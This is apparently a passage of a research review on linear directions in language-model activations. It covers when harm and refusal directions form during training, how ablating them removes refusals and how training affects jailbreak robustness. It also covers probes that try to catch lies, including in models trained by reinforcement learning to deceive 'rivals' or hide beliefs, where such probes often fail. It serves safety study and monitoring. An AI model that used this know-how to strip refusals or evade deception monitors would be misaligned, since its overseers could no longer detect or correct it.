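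Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested how widely harm is linearly readable across 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each family had a base model, a chat model and a public variant of the chat model from which others had removed the refusal direction. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the best method reached a mean AUROC of 0.982. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, it flagged 80 per cent of harmful ones. The AUROC of each variant without the refusal direction was within 0.003 of the chat model's, so harm was still readable after that direction was removed.

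Every harmful prompt in the dataset used for fitting ended with a full stop, and the harmless ones usually didn't, so punctuation alone separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation and also tested on other sources, where mean AUROCs were still at least 0.96. However, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, two dedicated classifiers that read only the text, did better than the directions. Harm can therefore be read from the activations of many models, but the result doesn't show that the activations contain more information about it than the text does.

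The direction depends heavily on the extraction rule. The main rule takes the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens in the prompt. Another takes the activation at the last token of the chat template, as Arditi and colleagues did. In the chat models, applying the two rules to the same formatted prompts gave directions about 73 degrees apart. Projecting the last-token direction out of the activations lowered AUROC under the last-token rule by 0.19 to 0.40 but changed it under the main rule by at most 0.02.

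Even so, an angle of 73 degrees is much smaller than expected by chance, and each direction detected harm with an AUROC above 0.9 under the other's rule. The two also describe different things, because a vector of largest values mixes entries from different tokens and so usually isn't an activation the model computes. Its values also tend to be larger for longer prompts. The angle is therefore a good reason not to call either vector *the* harm direction, but weak evidence that the model has two separate harm features.

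The direction was similar in the base and chat models of three families, with angles of 17 to 39 degrees between them, but in Gemma-3 the angle was 73 degrees. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.92 in the chat model, but at a 1 per cent false-positive rate it detected only 17.5 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1 per cent for the chat model's own direction. A harm detector may therefore need refitting after post-training even if its AUROC remains high.

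### Is safety separate from general ability?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that safety does not occupy its own small part of a model, although all these results might suggest that it does. They tested five Llama and Qwen models, and three of their four experiments concern weights. They first found the subspace in which the weights changed most between the base model and the aligned model. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in this subspace.

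Experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that the subspace is not specific to safety, because it affected mathematical ability as well as harmfulness. Updates in the subspace improved mathematics more than updates of equal size in random subspaces did, and harmful updates in it made the models more harmful. When the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and removed the part of the update in the subspace, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. When they compared updates directly, the useful and the harmful update overlapped the most.

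Alignment training also teaches models to follow instructions, so its largest weight changes may not be about safety. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiments with a subspace from fine-tuning on safe answers alone. This makes their conclusion about weights fairly strong, at least for subspaces built from the largest changes.

The fourth experiment concerns activations, and it might seem to contradict the steering results. For mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, Ponkshe and colleagues found the subspaces that contain most of the activations' total squared length. They compared two such subspaces, with *k*_A and *k*_B dimensions, using

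overlap = ‖*Q*_Aᵀ*Q*_B‖_F² / min(*k*_A, *k*_B)

Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between subspaces as the average squared cosine of the principal angles between them. The subspaces for harmful and useful prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, and sometimes more than the subspaces for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. They conclude that safety "is not linearly separable".

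This measure, like CKA, can miss an axis along which activations vary little, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose activations for harmful prompts have the form (*x*, 1) and those for harmless prompts (*x*, −1), where *x* has mean zero and variance 100 in both groups. The main subspace of each group is then the first axis, so the overlap is 1, even though the second entry separates the groups perfectly.

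Real models seem to resemble this case. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions were on average 82 degrees from the axis along which harmless prompts varied most, and Reblitz-Richardson found OLMo-3's refusal direction among the tenth of directions with the least variance. The overlap experiment didn't fit a harm direction or steer with one, so it can't refute the studies that did. It shows that harmful and useful prompts share most of their activation space, but a direction with little variance could still control refusal.

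The weight experiments and the steering results address different questions, because a direction in activations can control one behaviour even if the weights that produce and use it also serve many others. Ablating such a direction also has side effects. In the seven models for which Wollschläger and colleagues report scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score by 3 to 8 percentage points. Ablating their optimised directions instead reduced that loss by 40 per cent on average, which suggests that part of the loss came from irrelevant content in the difference in means. The rest may come from a real overlap between refusing and answering truthfully.

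## When do harm and refusal directions form during training?

Most studies of refusal examine finished models, so they can't show when a direction formed. Finding that out requires checkpoints saved during training, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo models. A 2026 study used 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to follow harm directions from the random starting weights to the final chat model, Instruct.

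Twenty-eight of these checkpoints come from the first and longest stage of pretraining, and seven come from two shorter stages after it. The other four are the base model and the SFT, DPO and Instruct versions. The first stage runs to about 1.41 million steps, according to *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), so step 100,000 is about 7 per cent of the way through it.

The researchers studied seven categories of harm, including violence, hate speech, financial crime and privacy violations. For each category, they computed the difference between the mean activations on up to 1,000 harmful prompts and on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They used layer 15 of every checkpoint because the direction there best separated harmful from harmless prompts in the final model. Using the same layer makes the checkpoints comparable, but earlier checkpoints may have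 represented harm better at other layers.

### High AUROC before any learning

On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even near the random starting weights. A model with random weights still turns different words into different vectors, so a direction can separate two sets of prompts that differ in vocabulary or format before the model has learned anything about harm. For example, this can happen if many harmful prompts contain "steal" and many harmless ones begin with "Write".

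*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same weakness in finished Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Classifiers trained on activations were at least 98 per cent accurate on prompts from their training datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases exceeded 95 per cent on most of the same datasets.

Removing the differences between harmful and harmless prompts one at a time can isolate the shortcut. The OLMo researchers first had a language model reword the test prompts, keeping their meaning but avoiding the vocabulary of the prompts used to find the directions. They then used matched prompts that Wang and colleagues had made by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In a third version, GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless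 copies, which brought back a difference in format.

| Test prompts | AUROC with random weights |
|---|---|
| From the same datasets | about 0.9 or higher |
| Reworded | about 0.6–0.8 in some categories, near 1 for violence and privacy |
| Harmful prompts and harmless copies in the same format | close to chance, roughly 0.5–0.7 |
| Harmful prompts and rephrased harmless copies | high again |

AUROC started near chance and rose fairly steadily during training only with the matched copies. Rewording wasn't enough, since a random network still got near-perfect scores on violence and privacy, which can't have come from understanding the prompts. Switching to a different harmful dataset didn't reliably remove the problem either. The last row shows that sentence form alone can act as a shortcut.

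Shuffling the labels, a common control, would not have revealed that telltale words and formats were raising the scores. The researchers shuffled the labels 20 times and got an average AUROC of 0.51, because those words and formats correlate with the real labels but not the shuffled ones. Testing a model with random weights is more informative. If that model scores well above 0.5, a high score after training is weak evidence that the trained model has learned the concept.

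Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the harmless copies of harmful prompts, but 83 to 100 per cent once the copies had been rephrased. The probes also flagged as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of safe prompts containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

These results show that the classifiers relied heavily on shortcuts, but they may also have learned something about harm. Suppose harmful prompts score 10, their harmless copies 6 and Alpaca instructions 0. A classifier with its threshold at 5 labels every copy harmful, yet the direction still ranks all harmful prompts above the copies, for an AUROC of 1. Something like this probably happened in OLMo 3, where AUROC on the matched prompts rose with training. The directions seem to contain some information about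 harm, mixed with a lot of information about wording and format.

### Changes by training stage

The cosines between the general harm directions of every pair of checkpoints form three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. The direction changes gradually within a block and more sharply between blocks. The boundary within pretraining falls between evenly spaced checkpoints, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of uneven sampling. The largest single shift is from the base model to SFT, and DPO and the final training stage change the direction little after that.

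All seven categories followed nearly the same course during training, and the mean activation on harmless prompts shifted at the same checkpoints as the means on harmful prompts. Much of the change therefore probably reflects a reorganisation of the whole activation space rather than something the model learned about harm.

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pattern for moral content in the same model. A three-dimensional subspace for moral content had a cosine of 0.869 with its eventual form at step 1,000 of pretraining, and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT, which also moved the harm directions, then rotated this subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it there.

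The directions for the seven harm categories stayed related but distinct. Violence and non-violent crime were close to the general harm direction, while privacy was the furthest from it, followed by hate speech. These relationships formed within the first few thousand steps and changed little afterwards, except that SFT brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the rest.

As with the eleven kinds of refusal, some overlap is inevitable because all the directions are measured from the same harmless mean. Some of the directions' arrangement was also present at step 0, when it could only have come from the prompts' wording and format. The privacy prompts may simply be worded differently from the others.

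### When harm directions begin to steer

Steering offers a check that does not depend on separating two datasets. The researchers steered the Instruct model with directions from six checkpoints and measured what share of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions it refused. Without steering, it refused about 31 per cent.

Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the text incoherent, and scaling them to a suitable length did not give reliable control over refusal. From about step 100,000 onwards, adding a small amount of the direction had modest but predictable effects. Directions from post-training worked much better, and even small amounts could raise refusals sharply.

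The model may already have had a concept of harm at the early checkpoints, even though the directions found there failed. Its activation space changed a great deal afterwards, so a direction that represented harm at step 1,000 might not represent it in the final model. Step 100,000 is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only six checkpoints.

Adding a harm direction sometimes made the model refuse nearly everything, but subtracting it lowered refusals only a little. This fits the earlier evidence that harm is only one of several inputs to refusal.

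### The refusal direction comes later

Harm directions from pretraining have some effect on the final model, but the refusal direction seems to come mostly from post-training. Reblitz-Richardson computed the refusal direction in the base and Instruct versions of OLMo 3 7B and found a cosine of only 0.155 between the two. That is about twice the upper end of what matched random directions would give (0.070), so the base model had at most a weak precursor. Noise probably doesn't explain the low cosine, because estimates from different halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

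Over 13 checkpoints near the end of pretraining, the precursor settled into a stable form but did not gradually approach the final refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with that direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

However, post-training may build the direction from what the base model already contains. Galichin and colleagues found features that control refusal in the base model Gemma-2-2B, and base models also contain axes that distinguish personas.

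*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a similar break in Llama-3.1-8B, using the base model and two separate descendants, an SFT version and Meta's Instruct model. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine with the other two, whereas the direction for true and false statements barely changed. The steering results are more mixed than the conclusion that the base direction transfers poorly:

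| Intervention | SFT model refuses (%) | Instruct model refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, no intervention | 99 | 98 |
| Ablate the model's own direction | 79 | 1 |
| Ablate the base direction | 99 | 95 |
| Harmless prompts, no intervention | 1 | 0 |
| Add the model's own direction | 100 | 100 |
| Add the base direction | 85 | 8 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on refusals in the Instruct model. In the SFT model, ablating it had no effect, but adding it made the model refuse most harmless prompts. Adding it in the base model raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1 to 59 per cent, so the base model evidently had a direction that could produce refusals.

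*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared the released training stages of a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its difference-in-means direction changed almost nothing. The SFT, DPO, RLVR and Instruct versions refused nearly every prompt, and ablation reduced their refusals. The directions in these four versions were closely aligned, so the later stages largely preserved the direction SFT had produced.

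The result for the base model depends on the method. Ablation can't remove refusals that a model doesn't make, so adding the direction would have been a better test, as the Llama results suggest. Labunets therefore claims only that this estimator found no functional direction.

As with Llama, ablation was much less effective in OLMo 2's SFT version than in its later versions. Preference training might make refusal depend more on a single direction, but the released versions also differ in their data and amount of training.

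Refusal directions also seem to survive preference training in other models. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested, in four model families, whether a refusal vector from the SFT checkpoint could still steer the model after several variants of preference training. The vector could still steer the model after every variant except one, which amplified refusal by steering the model during training.

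### Why refusal is so concentrated

Harmful requests cover many subjects, so it is surprising that one direction controls so many refusals. Labunets attributes this to the repetitive way in which refusals in training data begin. A model's output layer has a vector *w* for every word, and a word's score is essentially the dot product of *w* with the last layer's activation. When a training example teaches the model to begin its answer with word *r*, the loss pushes that activation along

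*w*ᵣ − (*p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + …)

where the *p*s are the probabilities that the model currently gives to each word. The first term is the same for every refusal that begins with the same word. If nearly all refusals begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for weapons, fraud and hate speech in much the same direction.

A lemma makes the role of repetition precise. Write the first words of *N* refusals as a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per word in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its first word and 0 elsewhere. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are at right angles and the squared singular values are simply the word counts. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest, is therefore

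stable rank = *N* / largest count = 1 / largest frequency

If eight refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 8/8 = 1. If four openings are used twice each, it is 8/2 = 4. If six refusals begin with "I", one with "Sorry" and one with "No", it is 8/6, or about 1.33. Varied openings therefore raise the stable rank much only if no single opening dominates.

The lemma concerns the training targets and does not carry over directly to the activations, because different words can have similar output vectors, the model's own predictions contribute the second term, and the gradient changes as it passes back through the layers. Experiments are needed to determine whether repetition concentrates refusal inside the network.

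Labunets took one tiny training step on the final model for each prompt and recorded how the activation changed. Training towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, while training towards a compliant answer or random words moved them the opposite way. The changes had a stable rank of about 1 to 3 for 60 prompts, close to that of the refusal activations. At the layer used for ablation, the main axis of the changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign.

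This is limited evidence about the axis's origins. A model that already refuses along one axis would probably move along it when trained to refuse more, however the axis arose. Repeating the test starting from the base model would give stronger evidence.

The fine-tuning experiment is a better test because it varies the first words of the refusals and keeps the prompts fixed. Labunets trained the final model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words in equal proportions. Each run ended once the model refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. With more varied first words, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

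Varied openings could therefore be a simple way to make refusals harder to remove from open-weight models. But the experiment used one small model that had already been through refusal training, and the simulated attacker removed only one direction. An attacker who removes several might still succeed, and Labunets does not consider varied openings a complete defence.

### Does drift explain robustness?

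If training creates and moves refusal directions, the distance they move might indicate how well a model resists attacks. Lan, Li and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (2026) by fine-tuning Mistral 7B for 500 steps in two ways. One was SFT on ordinary conversations. The other added adversarial training, which repeatedly searched for prompts the current model failed to refuse and trained it to refuse them.

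Drift here is the largest principal angle between a small refusal subspace at an early checkpoint and the corresponding subspace at step 500. It was 53 degrees after SFT and 43 degrees after adversarial training. The SFT model was also less robust. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the adversarially trained model.

Lan and colleagues conclude that the amount of drift doesn't explain robustness. Their result is evidence against the idea that more drift strengthens refusals, but it is compatible with drift weakening them. Two runs are too few to settle the question, especially since each had its own reference checkpoint and its own set of candidate directions.

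The robustness of the adversarially trained model was also limited. At step 50 none of the fixed attacks worked, but the model refused every safe prompt in an over-refusal test and gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary requests. By step 500 it refused 23 per cent of the safe prompts, and new attacks designed for that checkpoint succeeded 61 per cent of the time. The SFT model was not tested against attacks designed specifically for it.

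Unlike varied openings, adversarial training didn't spread refusal over more directions. The effective rank, another measure of how many directions are in use, stayed near 1.24 throughout. The best candidate for controlling refusal moved from layer 24 to the first layer between steps 100 and 250. But ablating a three-dimensional subspace there at step 500 raised refusals of safe prompts from 23 to 97 per cent. Since removing these directions caused refusals, they are unlikely to produce refusal themselves, and may be necessary for the model to answer normally.

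*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three methods of training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: SFT; reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), in which the example answers begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe; and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In every model family, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the Ra-SFT direction.

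| | SFT (%) | Ra-SFT (%) | ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, Llama | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Successful jailbreaks, Gemma | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Successful jailbreaks, Qwen | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Safe prompts refused, Llama | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Safe prompts refused, Gemma | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Safe prompts refused, Qwen | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Two models with similar directions differed widely in their robustness to jailbreaks. In the later layers of Gemma, the SFT and ORPO directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8, yet jailbreaks succeeded 44 per cent of the time against one model and 3 per cent against the other. On this test, SFT was closer in robustness to Ra-SFT than to ORPO, although its direction was less similar to Ra-SFT's.

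Some of ORPO's advantage may come from its training data. ORPO requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods shared a set of 20,000. They nevertheless describe the data as fixed and attribute the differences to the training objective.

The Ra-SFT direction may also be distinct because of how the models begin their answers. In Gemma and Qwen, the Ra-SFT models start every answer with a marker that opens their reasoning, whether or not they go on to refuse. At the end of the prompt, they are therefore about to produce the same token in both cases. Under Labunets's account, the refusal direction there should then be different. But the marker is at best part of the explanation, because Llama's Ra-SFT version often answers without visible reasoning and its direction still differed.

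Cosines also don't measure how strongly a model uses a direction. In Gemma, the difference between harmful and harmless activations, relative to their length, grew unusually large in the late layers of the ORPO model, which could help explain why this model resisted so many jailbreaks. In Qwen, this relative difference peaked in the middle layers of both the SFT and ORPO models, but the ORPO model was still much more robust to jailbreaks.

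## Can truth and deception directions detect lying and cheating?

A lie detector that reads activations would be most useful when a lie can't be detected from the text alone, for example when a model denies knowing something that it knows. Like harm probes, such detectors can rely on shortcuts in wording and format. Lies are also difficult to label, because a statement is only a lie if the model believed something other than what it wrote.

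### Four kinds of false answer

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, under which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia makes a *false statement*, but it isn't lying if it believes the answer is Sydney. In an *instructed lie*, the prompt tells a model that knows the answer is Canberra to give a wrong one. In *strategic deception*, nobody asks the model to lie, but it has a goal that a lie would serve, such as hiding an illegal trade. A *rewarded false answer* comes from a model that was rewarded in training for saying "Sydney". That model may still believe the answer is Canberra, may have come to believe the false answer, or may have learned to give it automatically.

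Probes for lying differ mainly in the labels used to train them. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt several earlier linear probes, including these five:

| Probe | Training examples | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | True and false statements about cities and translations | Whether the statement is true |
| Instruction | True facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | Which order the model received |
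| Role-play | Answers by characters with a reason to lie or be truthful | Whether the answer was deceptive |
| Context | Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | Whether the answer contradicts it |
| Follow-up | Replies to "Did you lie?" | Whether the previous answer was an instructed lie |

The instruction probe was trained on two sets of the same true facts, which differ only in whether the prompt called for honesty or dishonesty, so its training text contains no lies. None of the five probes was trained on false answers that had been rewarded, and only the role-play probe was trained on anything like strategic deception.

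### Strong early results

The instruction probe nevertheless did well on strategic deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and tested it on cases such as a simulated trader concealing insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that it reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out deception. This suggested that a direction learned from simple instructions might detect deception in general.

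Part of the original result came from a mistake in setting the threshold. The probe scores an answer by averaging its token scores, but the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive role-play answers caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The mistake did not affect the AUROCs.

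Another problem is that a probe trained on instructions may simply detect instructions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on similar pairs and tested them on two other datasets. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a dataset where, as in training, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the system prompt differed. The best probe reached only 0.706 on the other dataset, where the answers themselves differed. Model size may partly explain the low score, since the instruction probe scored 0.964 on that dataset with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

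Results were worse still for models that had learned to deceive during training. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which, after reinforcement learning, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 (standard deviation 0.261) outside the domain the probes were trained on. This happened even though the reinforcement learning never penalised what the probes detected. Another study reported an AUROC of 0.374 for prompted deception.

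Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the concealed belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, which is 0.5 for guessing. The instruction probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models' lies, and the follow-up probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so the instruction probe could still partly separate lies from honest answers, but its threshold no longer worked.

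### When the truth is also the expected answer

Jayabahu shows that the choice of training examples can produce an AUROC below 0.5, so a score that low doesn't establish that a model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it. In the experiment, the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite answer.

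| Trial | True bit | Expected answer | Score of a probe that tracks the truth | Score of a probe that tracks the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the training examples include only allies, the true bit and the expected answer always have the same value. Both probes in the table then fit the data perfectly, and more tests on allies can't distinguish them. But on rival trials, the probe that tracks the truth has an AUROC of 1 as a truth detector, while the one that tracks the expected answer has an AUROC of 0. The second probe would seem to show that the model had hidden the truth, even if the truth were easy to read from its activations.

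The two readings of such a probe are linked by an exact rule. On rival trials, the expected answer is always 1 minus the true bit. Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, so for any probe trained only on allies

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1.

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals is therefore also a detector of the expected answer with an AUROC of 0.994.

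Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. The model answered each trial with one of two letters, which the prompt reassigned to 0 and 1 each time, so a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the letter. Truth probes fitted on ally trials averaged 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

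The mixed probe does more than reverse the ally probe's score, which would make it right about rivals but wrong about allies. A linear probe also can't compute the bit from the expected answer and the user's role, because no weighted sum of the two is correct in all four rows of the table. The activations must therefore contain the bit in some other linearly readable form.

That form may just be a copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright, so Jayabahu also tested a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. In the reward-trained model, where the prompt stated the bit, the probe had reached 1.000 by layer 4. The late rise is evidence against simple copying. But attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to lie to rivals about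 an inferred bit failed, so the main result covers only stated facts.

The mixed probe in the comparison also had about twice as many training examples, including rival trials labelled with the truth. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have no such examples. The result also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Adding it to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

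Probes fitted on allies don't always invert, either. They kept AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on two other reward-trained models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this confusion caused the earlier scores of 0.376 and 0.374. But a score below chance is not enough to show that a model's information about the truth is hidden or lost.

### Refitting can create differences

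The same ambiguity affects comparisons between prompts or checkpoints. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 system prompts that worded the instruction about rivals differently. Ally probes fitted separately for each prompt had AUROCs on rivals from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe fitted on a reference prompt and used for all of them had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out allies, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. If the 14 prompts had been 14 checkpoints, the refitted probes' scores would have looked like evidence of large changes in how the model represents truth.

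A fixed probe can also give misleading results. Jayabahu fitted mixed probes on stated bits and applied them to inferred bits, where their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, but refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting results for both fixed and refitted probes helps to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the probe.

### Training on cases where truth and compliance conflict

Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar confusion in probes trained on ordinary questions. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer as characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted a character's false answers as lies because they contradicted what the model consistently says as a normal assistant. In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, the true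 and false answers both followed the character's prompt.

A third test checked whether the probe tracked truth rather than compliance with instructions. The prompt asked for the answer to "7 + 6" in square brackets. The probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, above "[11]", which follows the instruction but is false.

| Probe | AUROC, separate prompts | AUROC, character's prompt for both | AUROC, truth against obedience |
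|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truth, with conflicting instructions added | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All five earlier probes scored below chance in the third test, even the truth probe, which was trained on statements labeled true or false. In that probe's training data, the model had been asked to state a fact, so a true statement also followed the instruction.

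Von Klinski and colleagues propose the probe in the last row as a remedy. They added training questions whose system prompt demands the wrong answer, included both the right and the wrong answer to each, and labelled the answers by truth. The probe's perfect score in the third test is unsurprising, because its training data contained the same kind of conflict. The 0.976 in the second test is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

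### A perfect score from a shared template

Testing a probe on new subjects may help show whether it has learned something general. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Probes trained on honest and false answers in any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

However, every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the fiction game would also score 1.000 on every subject. Nyoma acknowledges that the test changed the facts but kept the prompt template, which revealed whether each answer was a lie.

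In a harder test, Nyoma changed the template, training probes on the fiction game and testing them on a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false, and vice versa. To move probes between Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, Nyoma described activations by their similarity to 48 shared prompts, much like Kim and Han's anchors. With a new template and a new model family, the mean AUROC was 0.821. The probes had therefore learned more than the wording of one template, but in both games the model is told to say something false, so the probes may still have detected the request to lie.

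The lying prompts were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to almost 0. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so it is unclear whether matching the lengths or the filler itself caused the drop. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided both problems by putting the honest and the false answer after the same prompt.

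### Choosing principal components that transfer

Restricting a probe to certain parts of the activation can improve it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) dataset. They reduced the activations to the first 100 principal components of the role-play data and looked for a subset of these components that transfers to other datasets.

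They first selected components one at a time by their effect on labelled examples from the target dataset. A real monitor would not have these examples, so this only estimates how well any selection could do. They then had a language model read the role-play examples at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would hold elsewhere. This method used no target data and selected 19 components.

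| Target dataset | AUROC, full activations | AUROC, chosen by a language model | AUROC, chosen using target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the other insider-trading dataset, the full activations already gave 0.874, and the choice of components made little difference. Selecting the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on the two datasets in the table, so the gain doesn't come just from using fewer dimensions. Using the components that a role-play-trained probe relied on most gave no better transfer than using the full activations, which suggests that such a probe depends heavily on features specific to role-play. The evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, and the sandbagging result is still poor.

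### Persona coordinates

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) derive the subspace from roles that a model plays. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. The method builds on the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how strongly a model acts as its usual assistant self.

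Mahadik and Skapars computed the principal components of these vectors and trained probes on each answer's projections onto the first three components. They did the same for sycophancy, using flatterers and critics, and tested on five datasets for each behaviour. When the training and test datasets differed, these probes usually had a higher AUROC than probes on the full activations. AUROC improved most where the probes on the full activations had transferred badly. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the three-component probes sometimes did worse.

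The advantage of this method didn't carry over to a much larger model. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) repeated it in Llama-3.3-70B with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that models produced. When trained on one dataset and tested on the others, the three-component probes averaged an AUROC of 0.639, against 0.732 for the full activations. A simpler method, the difference in means between deceptive and honest characters, averaged 0.832, and 0.916 after the researchers added ten roles concerned with knowing or denying things.

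The extended direction also beat probes on the full activations in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B, by 0.094 and 0.175. In Qwen2.5-72B it was worse by 0.106. Qwen had often failed to stay in character, but the extended direction still did worse with a second set of prompts that largely fixed this. In Llama, the extended direction was better than directions from randomly chosen roles, so the contrast between honesty and deception matters. But the gain from the ten added roles was within the range of gains from adding random roles.

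### Detecting the words of a denial

One Liars' Bench dataset contains hazardous questions that a model can answer but often claims it can't. Nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers are not. Simply checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama, without using its activations.

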